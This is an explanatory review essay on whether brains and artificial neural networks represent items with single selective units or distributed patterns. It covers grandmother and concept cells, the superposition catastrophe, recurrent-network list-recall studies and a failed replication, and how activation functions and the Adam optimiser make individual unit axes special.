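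Page considers this a partial retreat from distributed codes. Plaut and McClelland reply that if the cortex could learn quickly without interference, nothing would explain why the brain has two systems. They add that sparse distributed codes scale much better than strictly localist ones. The argument from interference supports codes with little overlap, and one unit per item is only one way to get them.

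Distributed codes make it harder to represent several items at once. Suppose four units represent A as 1100, B as 0011, C as 1010 and D as 0101. A and B together activate all four units, and so do C and D, so the two pairs are indistinguishable. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe, which is different from feature superposition. With one unit per item, each pair of items activates a different pair of units. Bowers and colleagues propose that the cortex contains selective neurons because short-term memory must hold several things at once without this ambiguity, and they trained networks to test the idea.

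Hinton and colleagues recognised the difficulty in 1986 and suggested using a separate group of units for each role, so that in "chimpanzees like onions" one group represents the animal and another the food. This helps less with a list of items that all have the same role. Using one unit per item does not solve every version of the problem either. If some units represent the horizontal positions of dots and others the vertical positions, two dots activate two units of each kind, and the activations do not show which horizontal position goes with which vertical position. Units that respond to combinations would solve this, but it is unclear how many combinations would need their own units.

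### Cells for people and cells for mixtures

The most famous evidence for selective neurons comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus, in eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures, then in later sessions showed three to eight versions of any that had produced a response. Of 993 recorded signals, 343 came from single neurons and the rest from small groups of neurons. In the later sessions, 132 of the signals responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object.

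One neuron fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, so visual resemblance cannot explain its responses. The Aniston neuron would pass the strict localist test that Gale and colleagues applied to AlexNet, but it was tested on only 87 pictures, while AlexNet's units were tested on hundreds of thousands.

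Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each of these neurons codes for only one thing. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object. The sessions also covered only a tiny fraction of possible pictures, and finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each neuron responds to others. A calculation supports their caution. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things a person knows, or 0.5%, and the person sees pictures of 94 different things. If the neuron responds to one of them, the chance that it does not respond to any of the other 93 is 0.995⁹³, or about 63%, so most such neurons would appear to respond to only one thing.

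Plaut and McClelland cite a 2008 estimate by Quian Quiroga and other researchers that each neuron in this region may respond to 50 to 150 objects. Bowers suggested that these could all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the estimate is based on distinct things, an estimated 0.2% to 1% of which activate a given neuron. A neuron that responded to only one thing would reach 0.2% only if there were just 500 things to represent.

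The Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, lists a neuron that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to a spider and a snake. These pairs don't fully support either side, because each neuron responds to more than one item but the items are clearly related.

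Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and short-term memory, can be much harder to label. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order, then complete one of two types of memory test. Many neurons responded to combinations of factors, such as a particular picture in a particular type of test, in ways that the factors' separate effects could not explain.

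Such mixtures can be useful. Suppose a monkey should look left for picture A in test 1 and picture B in test 2, and right in the other two cases. If one neuron signals the picture and another signals the test, no threshold on a weighted sum of their activities gives the correct answer in all four cases. Adding a third neuron that responds only to picture A in test 1 makes this possible. Rigotti and colleagues found that the population's responses spanned fewer dimensions when the monkeys made errors. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the mixtures help with the task. It does not rule out localist codes in other regions.

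### Observations that could settle the matter

A localist code can produce recordings that look distributed. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee studied 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys and found that the number of faces distinguishable from the neurons' responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons used. They concluded that the code was "truly distributed". To test this inference, Page built a network of 110 units, each tuned to one of 110 face pictures and responding less strongly the more a picture differed from its own.

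Page then analysed up to 14 units at a time, leaving out the unit tuned to the face on display each time. The number of distinguishable faces again grew exponentially with the number of units. Each extra unit added 0.23 to 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits for the monkeys' neurons. The remaining units were informative because a unit tuned to one face also responds to others according to how similar they are. For example, a unit tuned to someone's great-aunt will respond more to a grandmother who looks like her than to a wrestler who does not, so it carries information about both the grandmother and the wrestler.

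Measures of sparseness can also misclassify localist networks. Page's localist network scored 0.85 on a scale where other researchers take values above about 0.6 to indicate a very distributed code. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) point out in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* that correlated responses to different stimuli can make a population look sparse when it is not.

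Page's preferred evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by Sakai, Naya and Miyashita, who trained monkeys to associate pairs of patterns. Some neurons responded most to the patterns the monkeys had learned, and less as the experimenters altered those patterns. Page argues that localist theories predict this result, unlike fully distributed theories. But these neurons responded to both patterns in a pair, so they are localist only if the pair counts as one item.

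Relearning provides a clearer test of whether a network uses a separate unit for each word. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link words to meanings, then added noise to its connections until its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained it with a few words left out, it improved on those words too, even though the links between words and meanings were random. If each word had its own unit, retraining on some words would not restore the others.

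| Observation | Does it separate localist from distributed codes? |
|---|---|
| One item activates several units | No, because localist units respond to similar items and may have copies |
| A unit responds to one item out of 100 | No, because it may respond to items outside the sample |
| Few units are active at once | No, because either code can be sparse |
| Distinguishable items grow exponentially with units recorded | No, because localist units also carry information about other items |
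| Removing a unit and all its copies eliminates one item and spares the rest | Yes, in favour of a localist code |
| Relearning some items restores others with no relation to them | Yes, in favour of a distributed code |

Page doubts that recordings alone could rule out localist codes in a brain, because researchers would need to record from most of the relevant cells and test most of the items those cells represent. In an artificial network, researchers can record from every unit, test every training item and delete any units.

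### A moving definition

Part of the dispute is over what "grandmother cell" means. The term began in a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, as a joke about a fictional surgeon who removed the cells that coded for a patient's mother and then turned to grandmothers. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that the term never acquired a clear scientific meaning. It could refer to a cell for one particular grandmother or for grandmothers in general, and it was unclear whether the cell should respond only to sight or also to sound and smell. Barwich accuses recent defenders of grandmother cells of trying to "redefine a notion into existence", and attributes cells like the Aniston neuron to sparse coding, in which small groups of cells form learned associations between familiar things.

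The charge fits the main target, Asim Roy, fairly well. In *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013), Roy began with a cell for one specific and complex concept, but then counted categories such as animals and houses as complex concepts too, so any cell selective for a category became evidence for grandmother cells. Max Coltheart, who also works on localist models, rejected this kind of extension in a comment on Bowers's blog post, arguing that a grandmother is a single person and that a cell for a category is by definition not a grandmother cell.

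In a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, Roy (2020) answered that cells like the Aniston neuron, usually called concept cells, have all the defining properties of grandmother cells. Both kinds respond selectively to a complex concept, whether a person sees it or hears its name. Roy also claimed that a cell whose activity has a meaning of its own cannot belong to a population code. The 1981 reading model is a counterexample, because each of its letter units has a clear meaning and is also part of the pattern for a word.

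Barwich's charge is less convincing against Page, whose definition has barely changed since 2000, but that definition is very hard to refute with recordings. Distributed theories are also flexible. Bowers argued in 2009 that sparse or localist codes in PDP networks would falsify a core claim of the PDP approach. Plaut and McClelland replied that the approach doesn't specify how many units should be active, or how similar the things that activate a unit should be.

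They also think Bowers confuses activity with knowledge. In the reading model, the word *time* activates many units, but the knowledge that it is a word lies only in the connections of one word unit, so deleting that unit would remove the word from the model's vocabulary. On this view, a neuron's selective response is weak evidence about where the brain stores knowledge.

### Predictions for trained networks

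Plaut and McClelland expect training to produce whatever code suits the task. Networks should learn dense codes when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English aloud, because overlapping patterns help. In tasks such as naming faces, where similar inputs may need unrelated outputs, overlap causes interference, so networks should learn sparser codes. In 2000, Plaut and McClelland described this relationship between task and code as not particularly well documented.

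Advocates of distributed representations do not expect individual units to usually match meaningful features. In a 1986 experiment, Hinton trained a network to learn the relationships within two family trees. On some training runs, individual units came to represent nationality, generation or branch of the family. More often, these features corresponded to directions in the activation space of several units.

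Page does not expect standard training to produce a unit for each word or face, and he sees this as a weakness of these networks as models of the mind. Bowers disagrees in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (2017), where he claims that deep networks often learn localist codes, even when they process items one at a time. Gale and colleagues found no localist units in the hidden layers of AlexNet they examined, which counts against a broad version of this claim. Bowers and colleagues also make a narrower prediction that a network is more likely to learn localist codes if it must hold several items at once. Researchers can test this by training networks on the same items and varying only how many items each network must hold at once.

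## When recurrent networks learn one unit per item

One prediction is that holding several items at once leads networks to learn localist codes. Most tests of this prediction have used recurrent networks that recall short lists of words, and the results conflict.

### When a blend is ambiguous

*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) illustrates the superposition catastrophe with Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 example of a network with four units, one each for a triangle, a square, the top of the picture and the bottom. The table compares this code with one that has a unit for each combination of shape and position.

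| Object | Shared units (triangle, square, top, bottom) | One unit per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle at the top | 1010 | 1000 |
| Square at the bottom | 0101 | 0100 |
| **Sum** | 1111 | 1100 |
| Square at the top | 0110 | 0010 |
| Triangle at the bottom | 1001 | 0001 |
| **Sum** | 1111 | 0011 |

The shared units give 1111 for both pairs of objects, whereas the combination units give different sums.

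Some sets of distributed patterns avoid this ambiguity. Suppose three items have the patterns 110, 011 and 101. Each unit is active for two items, but the three possible pairs have different sums: 121, 211 and 112. If the units can only be on or off, however, every pair gives 111. The ambiguity therefore depends on which patterns the network uses and how many levels of activity its units can have.

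Larger networks can store a lot in overlapping patterns. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculates that networks that add random patterns together can retain about half a bit per unit, or about 100 bits for 200 units. Identifying seven words from a vocabulary of 300, in any order, takes about 45 bits. The comparison is rough because the theory describes idealised networks, but it suggests that lack of capacity alone would not force 200 units to become selective. Training might still favour selective units if they are easier to learn. In related work on feature superposition, Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate far more overlap if its items never occur together.

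### Units for words and letters

Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis tested the prediction in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). Each made-up word had a consonant, a vowel and another consonant. Each position had ten options, with pairs such as "ea" counting as one letter, so there were 1,000 possible words. A recurrent network with 200 hidden units received a list one word at a time. After the last word, it had to activate the output units for all the words at once, so it did not have to recall their order. Each network trained on lists of a single length (one, three, five or seven words) drawn from a vocabulary of 30 or 300 words.

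Bowers and colleagues measured a unit's selectivity for a letter by taking its lowest activation for any word containing the letter and subtracting its highest activation for any other word. Any score above zero would pass the strict localist test that Gale and colleagues applied to AlexNet, but Bowers and colleagues called a unit localist only if its score exceeded 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. They scored selectivity for whole words in the same way.

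Networks trained on one word at a time rarely developed localist units. According to Martin, when networks trained on seven-word lists from a 30-word vocabulary and the input patterns for different letters overlapped, an average of 21 words had their own unit. When the vocabulary had 300 words, more than the number of hidden units, the networks developed units for letters instead. They averaged no letter units after training on single words, 6 after three-word lists, and 28 after lists of five or seven words.

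These results match the prediction closely, but the networks recalled only about 20% of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, where the pressure was greatest. The team also recorded the units' responses only to single words, so a unit that looked like a detector for "n" might have responded differently to the third word in a list.

### Recalling new words

The networks in the 2014 study could not produce a word outside their vocabulary, because each output unit stood for a familiar word. Researchers already disagreed about whether a network can recall new words. Botvinick and Plaut's *Short-term memory for serial order* (2006) described a recurrent network that read a list of letters, kept it as a pattern of activity across 200 hidden units and then reproduced the letters in order. They accepted that blended patterns can be ambiguous, but argued that the network resolved the ambiguity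 by favouring the sequences most likely given its training.

A preference for familiar sequences should make new items harder to recall. Bowers, Damian and Davis pursued this objection in *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models* (2009). They trained a version of the model on a small set of letters, and it usually failed when they tested it on a single new letter. Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network that learned 999 of 1,000 possible syllables and could recall the one they had left out.

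Bowers and colleagues suspected that the size of the vocabulary explained the difference. In their 2015 study, they trained networks with 200 hidden units to recall lists of up to nine words in order, using either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words. Each letter had its own input and output units, so the networks could in principle produce any of the 1,000 words. Training continued until the networks recalled half of all six-word lists, which took 3 million trials for the small vocabulary and 15 million for the large one. The researchers also trained networks on the same words one at a time.

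| Training | Recall of new words | Letters with a unit above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81% | 0 of 30 |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| 30 words, in lists | Very poor | 0 of 30 |
| 300 words, in lists | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 of 30 |

The results for single words show that 30 words contained enough information to learn how letters combine, so the need to hold lists must account for at least part of the poor recall of new words. Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on 30 words learned to interpret each blend as the most plausible set of familiar words. With 300 words, too many lists could have produced the same blend, so this strategy failed and the network learned letter units instead. It could then recall new words because it was no longer biased towards familiar ones.

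To find the selective units, the team recorded every hidden unit's response to all 1,000 words. In the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary, unit 18 was active for words containing "k" and nearly silent for the rest. When the team repeated the whole set of simulations five times, letter units appeared only in this condition, with an average of 12.4 above 0.5. A typical word strongly activated 14% of the hidden units, compared with 20% in the network trained on lists from the small vocabulary, so sparseness changed much less than selectivity.

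The team also considered whether networks learn selective units simply because a task is hard. They trained networks with as few as 10 hidden units on single words. Training took up to 10 million trials, and no unit scored above 0.5. They also rebuilt earlier list-learning models. The one that had failed on new letters had no units above 0.5, while two that had succeeded on new syllables had 18 and 12 such units.

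### What the letter units imply

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the cortex uses distributed codes because they help it generalise. But the cortex must also hold several new things at once, as when a person repeats "blip, blap". In the 2015 study, networks without letter units could recall either lists of familiar words or single new words, but not lists of new words. Bowers and colleagues conclude that generalisation may depend on localist codes when several items must be active together.

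This result challenges the claim that generalisation needs units with no clear meaning, but it does not show that networks generalise with one unit per word. The code was localist for letters and distributed for words, like the letter layer in the 1981 reading model. A new word could share letter units with familiar words, which is how advocates of distributed codes expect generalisation to work. The task also favoured letter units, because each letter had its own input and output unit and looked the same in every word.

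Bowers and colleagues then tested whether the network relied on its selective units. They removed 33 of them one at a time, including any with a score above 0.1. Of the 33, 29 switched on for a letter. Removing one of these 29 made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words containing the unit's letter, and on almost none of the others. Removing unit 152, which scored 0.42 for "i", made the network fail on every word containing "i". But removing unit 155, which scored 0.99 for the same letter, had no effect, and neither did removing the only unit selective for "x".

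In the published figures, the most selective units mattered less than the others. Removing one of the 14 units that scored at least 0.5 made the network fail on an average of 16% of the relevant words, compared with 33% for the 15 units that scored lower. Each of the other four units switched off for one letter and stayed on for the rest. When the team removed one that switched off for "v", the network failed on 97% of the words without a "v". The team concluded that such units belong to a distributed code.

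Martin argues that the partial failures show the letter units were also part of a distributed code. Bowers and colleagues suggest that other units for the same letter sometimes compensated for the loss, although they accept that this cannot explain the result for "x". Removing all of a letter's units at once would have been a better test.

### A failed replication

Martin, a doctoral student in Bowers's department at the University of Bristol, tried to reproduce the 2014 results. The new networks were trained on the same task, with the same number of hidden units and the overlapping letter patterns that had produced the most localist units. No unit in the 120 trained networks scored above 0.5. Selective units were no more common after training on long lists than after training on single words.

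The networks still learned the task. Those with simple recurrent units, like the originals, recalled 29% to 36% of seven-word lists from the large vocabulary. Martin also used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which have gates that control what they keep and discard. These networks recalled 98% of these lists, and none of their units was selective for a letter even by the weakest standard, a score above zero. A recurrent network can therefore avoid the superposition catastrophe without localist units.

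Martin then measured selectivity in untrained networks with random weights. One unit scored 0.498 for a word, higher than any unit in the trained networks. With the same range of initial weights as in 2014, untrained networks averaged about 20 units that scored above 0.1 for a word, compared with 22 after training. Selective units were more common with 30 words than with 300, in both trained and untrained networks. Chance can explain this, since each letter appeared in only three of the 30 words, and three words are more likely than 30 to all have the highest activations by accident.

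Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 2014 results. Letter units appeared there with the large vocabulary, where accidental ones should be extremely rare, and became more common as the lists grew longer. Several differences between the studies might matter:

- **Network and training:** Martin used different software and a different method for adjusting the weights, because networks with settings close to the original ones failed to learn. The original networks also started each list with their hidden units half active, while Martin's started at zero. Using the original range of initial weights raised selectivity but did not reproduce the effect of list length.
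- **Measure:** Both studies used the same gap between activations. Martin also counted units with much lower scores, so the choice of measure cannot explain why localist units were missing. But Martin tested every position in a list, and in the first experiment only about a third of the selective units responded to the same word or letter in all of them.
- **Task:** Martin did not repeat the 2015 experiment, in which the networks recalled words in order and had to produce new ones. The failed replication therefore says little about whether letter units help with new words.

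The network in the 2015 study recalled lists from the small vocabulary without any selective units, which weakens the general prediction. Holding several items at once seems to produce selective units only under some training conditions, which neither team has identified. An obvious next step would be to run the original software with one setting changed at a time.

### Systematic tasks

Martin had more success in raising selectivity by changing how inputs relate to outputs. These experiments used feedforward classifiers, which process each input in a single pass and keep no running state. A task is systematic if similar inputs belong to the same class, and arbitrary if they do not. To make a handwritten-digit task more arbitrary, Martin shuffled the labels among the images of some digits. With eight of the ten digits shuffled, about 4,000 of the roughly 6,500 hidden units were most selective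 for one of the two unshuffled digits.

To make the task more systematic, Martin added four bright pixels to every image of a digit, in a position unique to that digit. Marking five digits raised the units' average informedness from 0.52 to 0.60, but marking all ten raised it only to 0.55. Only 12 of the 30,231 units in this experiment perfectly separated one digit from the rest. Systematic tasks therefore made units more selective on average but produced almost no localist units.

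Plaut and McClelland predicted sparser codes for arbitrary tasks. Martin's experiments with artificial data support this, since units were active for a smaller share of inputs when the task was arbitrary. But the units were also less selective. This difference in selectivity may come partly from the inputs rather than from learning, because even a unit with random weights will tend to respond similarly to images that look alike.

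### Items learned separately

Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, objects that neither Bowers nor Martin tested the relevant ability. People can imagine an apple and a car together even if they have never seen the two together, but the networks in both studies had been trained to hold several words at once. The objection applies less well to the 2015 study, which Garagnani does not discuss. That network recalled lists of new words, although it had been trained on their letters in other combinations.

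Garagnani argues that standard feedforward networks cannot keep two separately learned concepts active and distinct, because their patterns overlap and the sum is ambiguous. Garagnani attributes this to backpropagation, the usual training method, which traces errors back through the layers and adjusts all the weights that contributed to them. In this account, backpropagation spreads each item across the whole network, so no unit becomes fully selective.

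Garagnani trained a network modelled on the brain, with six areas of 625 excitatory cells each and sparse connections between neighbouring areas. Its learning rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together and weakens connections between cells that are not. The network was trained on 12 pairs of patterns, presented separately. Each pair came to activate its own group of strongly connected cells, called a cell assembly, and two assemblies shared less than 5% of their cells on average.

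In a demonstration, one assembly stayed active without input while Garagnani activated a second. The two remained distinct and did not interfere with each other while both were active. The second faded once its input stopped, so the network could not hold both items in memory without continued input.

The argument against standard networks is weaker. Garagnani points out that infinitely many pairs of vectors have the same sum, but a network only has to distinguish between sums of patterns it has learned. For example, the patterns 110, 011 and 101 overlap, yet each pair has a different sum. The claim that backpropagation never produces fully selective units is also too strong. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) reports localist units in feedforward networks, and Martin's 12 perfectly selective units are also counterexamples. Such units are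 still rare in many networks, including the image classifiers that Gale and colleagues studied.

Garagnani's simulation suggests another possible origin for selective units. Its cells became selective even though the network never had to hold two items at once during training, so the superposition catastrophe cannot have been the cause. Garagnani attributes their selectivity to the combination of the learning rule and sparse connections. Training the same six-area network with backpropagation would help separate the effects of the learning rule from those of the connections.

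## Why the activation function can give single units a special role

A layer's activation vector can point in any direction, and only a tiny share of directions lie close to a single unit's axis. If nothing in the network distinguished these axes from other directions, learned features would almost never line up with them, whatever the task. The activation function is the most obvious thing that distinguishes them.

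### Rotating a layer

Consider a network with no activation function, in which one layer multiplies the input *x* by a weight matrix *W*₁ and the next multiplies the result by *W*₂. A rotation *R* turns every vector without changing its length, and the transposed matrix *R*ᵀ undoes the turn. Inserting both between the layers changes nothing:

*W*₂*W*₁*x* = *W*₂(*R*ᵀ*R*)*W*₁*x* = (*W*₂*R*ᵀ)(*RW*₁)*x*

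The right-hand side describes a network with different weights and hidden activations but the same output for every input. If one version has a unit that responds only to lipsticks, countless equivalent versions spread that response over all the units. All of these versions perform the task equally well, so task performance is no basis for preferring one.

Now suppose the hidden layer applies an activation function *f*, so that the output is *W*₂*f*(*z*), where *z* = *W*₁*x*. Inserting the rotation before *f* and undoing it afterwards gives *W*₂*R*ᵀ*f*(*Rz*). This is sure to match the original output only if

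*f*(*Rz*) = *Rf*(*z*)

In other words, rotating before applying *f* must have the same effect as rotating afterwards. Mathematicians then say that *f* commutes with *R*. ReLU fails this test. Take *z* = (1, −1) and an anticlockwise rotation of 45 degrees:

- Rotating and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0).
- Applying ReLU and then rotating gives (0.71, 0.71).

Swapping the two units, by contrast, gives (0, 1) whether the swap comes before or after the activation function. If a function applies the same formula to each unit, it commutes with every permutation *P*, a matrix that only reorders the units: *f*(*Pz*) = *Pf*(*z*). A rotation-symmetric function has to satisfy *f*(*Rz*) = *Rf*(*z*) for every rotation *R*, which is a much stronger condition because even two units have infinitely many rotations but only two possible orders. An ordinary activation function therefore fixes the set of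 axes but not which unit does which job.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument shows that training can treat the axes differently from other directions, but not that it will. Suppose the constant added in each ReLU unit is large enough to keep the unit's total positive for every input. ReLU then leaves the totals unchanged, so the layer behaves as if it had no activation function. Rotations are harmless again, as long as the constants change to match.

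Even when the activation function affects the totals, features do not have to align with the axes. Applying the same function to every unit also gives a special role to the diagonals, such as the direction (1, 1), along which the units respond equally. The argument also doesn't limit how many unrelated features can share an axis, so it is compatible with polysemantic units.

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, suggests why training might nevertheless favour some directions. An ordinary activation function affects vectors differently depending on where they lie in activation space, and some of these effects will be more useful than others. Training should move activation vectors towards the useful regions. Because the function treats all units alike, each useful region recurs around the other axes, so a network can spread its vectors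 over many such regions and still keep them distinct. This hypothesis needs experimental support.

### An early rotation experiment

When David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017, they tested whether units are more interpretable than other directions in activation space. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a random rotation to the layer's activation vectors. A rotation preserves all the information in the vectors, so a classifier that takes the layer as input could compensate for it exactly. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one coordinate fell by 80%, and it fell by less when the rotation was smaller.

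The result shows that units in this layer matched the labelled concepts better than random directions did. If every direction were equally meaningful, as Szegedy and colleagues had concluded from their sets of images, the rotation should have replaced some concepts with others and left the total about the same. But random directions are a weak baseline, because a deliberate search might have found directions that matched concepts better than the units did. The count also depended on Network Dissection's list of concepts and its low threshold for a match.

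Bau and colleagues could not identify what caused the alignment, because they rotated a network that was already trained. The network's activation function, training algorithm and data might all have contributed. Separating their effects requires training networks that differ in only one of these respects.

### A rotation-symmetric activation function

Bird did this for the activation function. The ordinary networks used tanh, which squeezes each unit's value into the range from −1 to 1. The others used a rotation-symmetric version, which applies tanh to the length of the whole vector, ‖*z*‖, and keeps its direction:

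*f*(*z*) = tanh(‖*z*‖) × *z*/‖*z*‖

For *z* = (1, −1), the length falls from 1.41 to 0.89 and the output is (0.63, −0.63). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.89, 0) whether the rotation comes before or after this step. With ordinary tanh, the result is (0.89, 0) if the rotation comes first and (1.08, 0) if it comes second. The two functions give the same output for vectors that lie along an axis.

The networks were autoencoders, which compress an input into a small layer and then reconstruct it. Bird trained them on small colour photographs from the CIFAR collection, with a compressed layer of 18 units. A classifier would have been less suitable because its output layer has one unit per class, which could give axes a special role regardless of the activation function. The activation function came after the 18-unit layer, so any alignment within that layer had to come from the trained weights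 rather than from the function acting directly on the layer's values.

Bird trained five networks with each function. To visualise the 18-dimensional vectors, he selected those near the plane through each pair of axes and overlaid the results for all 153 planes. In the networks with ordinary tanh, the vectors gathered into narrow beams, usually along the axes or the diagonals between them. With the rotation-symmetric function, they spread out more smoothly, with no particular concentration along the axes.

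During training, the typical number of points that passed the selection rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 in the ordinary networks but stayed near 2,000 in the rotation-symmetric ones. These counts exaggerate the difference because a vector close to one axis lies near 17 of the planes and can be counted many times.

Bird found a similar contrast with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Unlike tanh, Leaky ReLU does not level off for large inputs, so levelling off cannot explain both results. In deeper autoencoders, some rotation-symmetric networks also formed clusters, but mostly away from the axes. A rotation-symmetric function therefore allows clusters to form but does not cause training to place them on the axes.

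The evidence consists mainly of density plots, without a statistical measure of alignment. These plots can mislead, because the method produces faint clusters along the axes even for random data with no structure, as Bird showed. The beams in the ordinary networks were much stronger. More importantly, a beam along an axis does not show that the unit has one meaning, and Bird relies on his own earlier work for the link between clusters and meanings. The networks were also tiny, and he removed other influences present in typical models.

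In preliminary results, clustering went together with higher reconstruction error. Bird suggests that forcing varied inputs into a few beams discards information. But the two versions of tanh also differ in other ways. With 18 units, the output of ordinary tanh can have a length of up to 4.2, whereas the rotation-symmetric output never exceeds 1. A difference in error between the two kinds of network therefore need not come from the alignment itself.

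### Networks without fixed units

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, explores what else becomes possible when an activation function commutes with every rotation. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any weight matrix into three parts:

*W* = *R*Λ*Q*ᵀ

*R* and *Q* are rotations, possibly combined with reflections, and Λ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. If the activation functions on both sides are rotation-symmetric, the previous layer's weights can absorb *Q*ᵀ and the next layer's weights can absorb *R*. Only Λ remains, so each unit connects to one unit in the next layer. With 100 units per layer, this replaces 10,000 weights with 100 and leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to alternate layers removes about half the weights of a deep network.

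The diagonal entries show how strongly each connection acts, so an engineer can remove the weakest units with little effect on the output, or add spare units without changing it. Bird proposes changing a network's size this way during training.

Asking what unit 7 means in such a network makes little sense, because anyone can rotate the layer after training and get a different unit 7. Bird concludes that separate neurons result from the activation function's symmetry and are not fundamental to neural networks. Researchers could still look for meaningful directions, but they would have to choose the coordinates themselves. Bird suggests using independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. In his 2025 paper, he also warns that rotation-symmetric networks could be harder to audit, because many current interpretability tools rely on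 separate clusters.

### Special axes in the residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer has special axes even though the layers' weights could compensate for any rotation of it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the algebra for a simplified MLP layer, which adds the following to the stream *x*, where *σ* is the activation function:

*F*(*x*) = *W*_out *σ*(*W*_in *x*)

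Suppose a rotation *Q* turns the stream *x* into *Qx*, and the weights change to *W*_in*Q*ᵀ and *QW*_out. The activation function then receives *W*_in*Q*ᵀ*Qx* = *W*_in*x*, as before. The updated stream is *Qx* + *QF*(*x*) = *Q*(*x* + *F*(*x*)), which is the original result after the same rotation. Every later layer can adapt in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes, however, that in one common residual design for image classifiers, ReLU acts on the sum after each block, so the activation function does restrict which changes of coordinates are possible.

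Transformers do have one operation that can depend on the stream's axes. Before a layer takes input from the stream, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. One version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and both steps depend on the axes. Another, RMSNorm, omits the subtraction. If it also uses one factor for all coordinates, applying any rotation before or after it gives the same result.

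To detect special axes, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

Kurtosis = mean of (*x*ᵢ − mean)⁴ / [mean of (*x*ᵢ − mean)²]²

If features lie along random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should resemble draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose a vector has 1,279 such coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and one coordinate with a value of 20. Its kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation would spread the large value over all the coordinates and lower the kurtosis to about 3. In their transformer, Elhage and colleagues found that kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

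High kurtosis shows that some axes are special, but not that they are interpretable. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that the same coordinates took extreme values whatever the input text. They suspect that these coordinates do not correspond to any meaningful feature. A coordinate that is always large carries little information about the input. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual streams of separately trained small transformers differ by what looks like a random rotation, so most features may not align with the axes at all.

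Elhage and colleagues checked two other explanations before they settled on Adam. The first was LayerNorm, but replacing it with a rotation-symmetric version left the kurtosis at least as high. The second was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might be useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates, but rotating a trained model barely changed its performance.

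The models trained with fixed rotations had no extreme values in their streams. When all layers shared one rotation, extreme values remained in the coordinates that the layers used for their calculations, but they almost disappeared there when each layer had its own rotation. This suggests that layers build up the effect together when they share coordinates.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on the error. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and a running average *v* of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

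−*η* *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

where *η* is the learning rate and *ε* is a small constant. On the first step, *m*/√*v* is simply 1 or −1, so every weight changes by about the same amount.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (2, 1). Gradient descent moves against (2, 1) whichever coordinates it uses. Adam's first step moves against (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 2.12). Adam again moves against (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which is (1.41, 0) in the original ones. Adam's first step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, even when the problem and starting point are the same.

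*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives a more general analysis, showing that Adam commutes with reordering coordinates or flipping their signs, but not with general rotations. Tanh has the same symmetry. Singh also trained pairs of transformers whose attention weights differed only by a rotation that left the output unchanged. The two models stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of weights that determine their attention patterns differed by 56%. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does not test the residual stream's axes, because the rotations acted only within attention layers.

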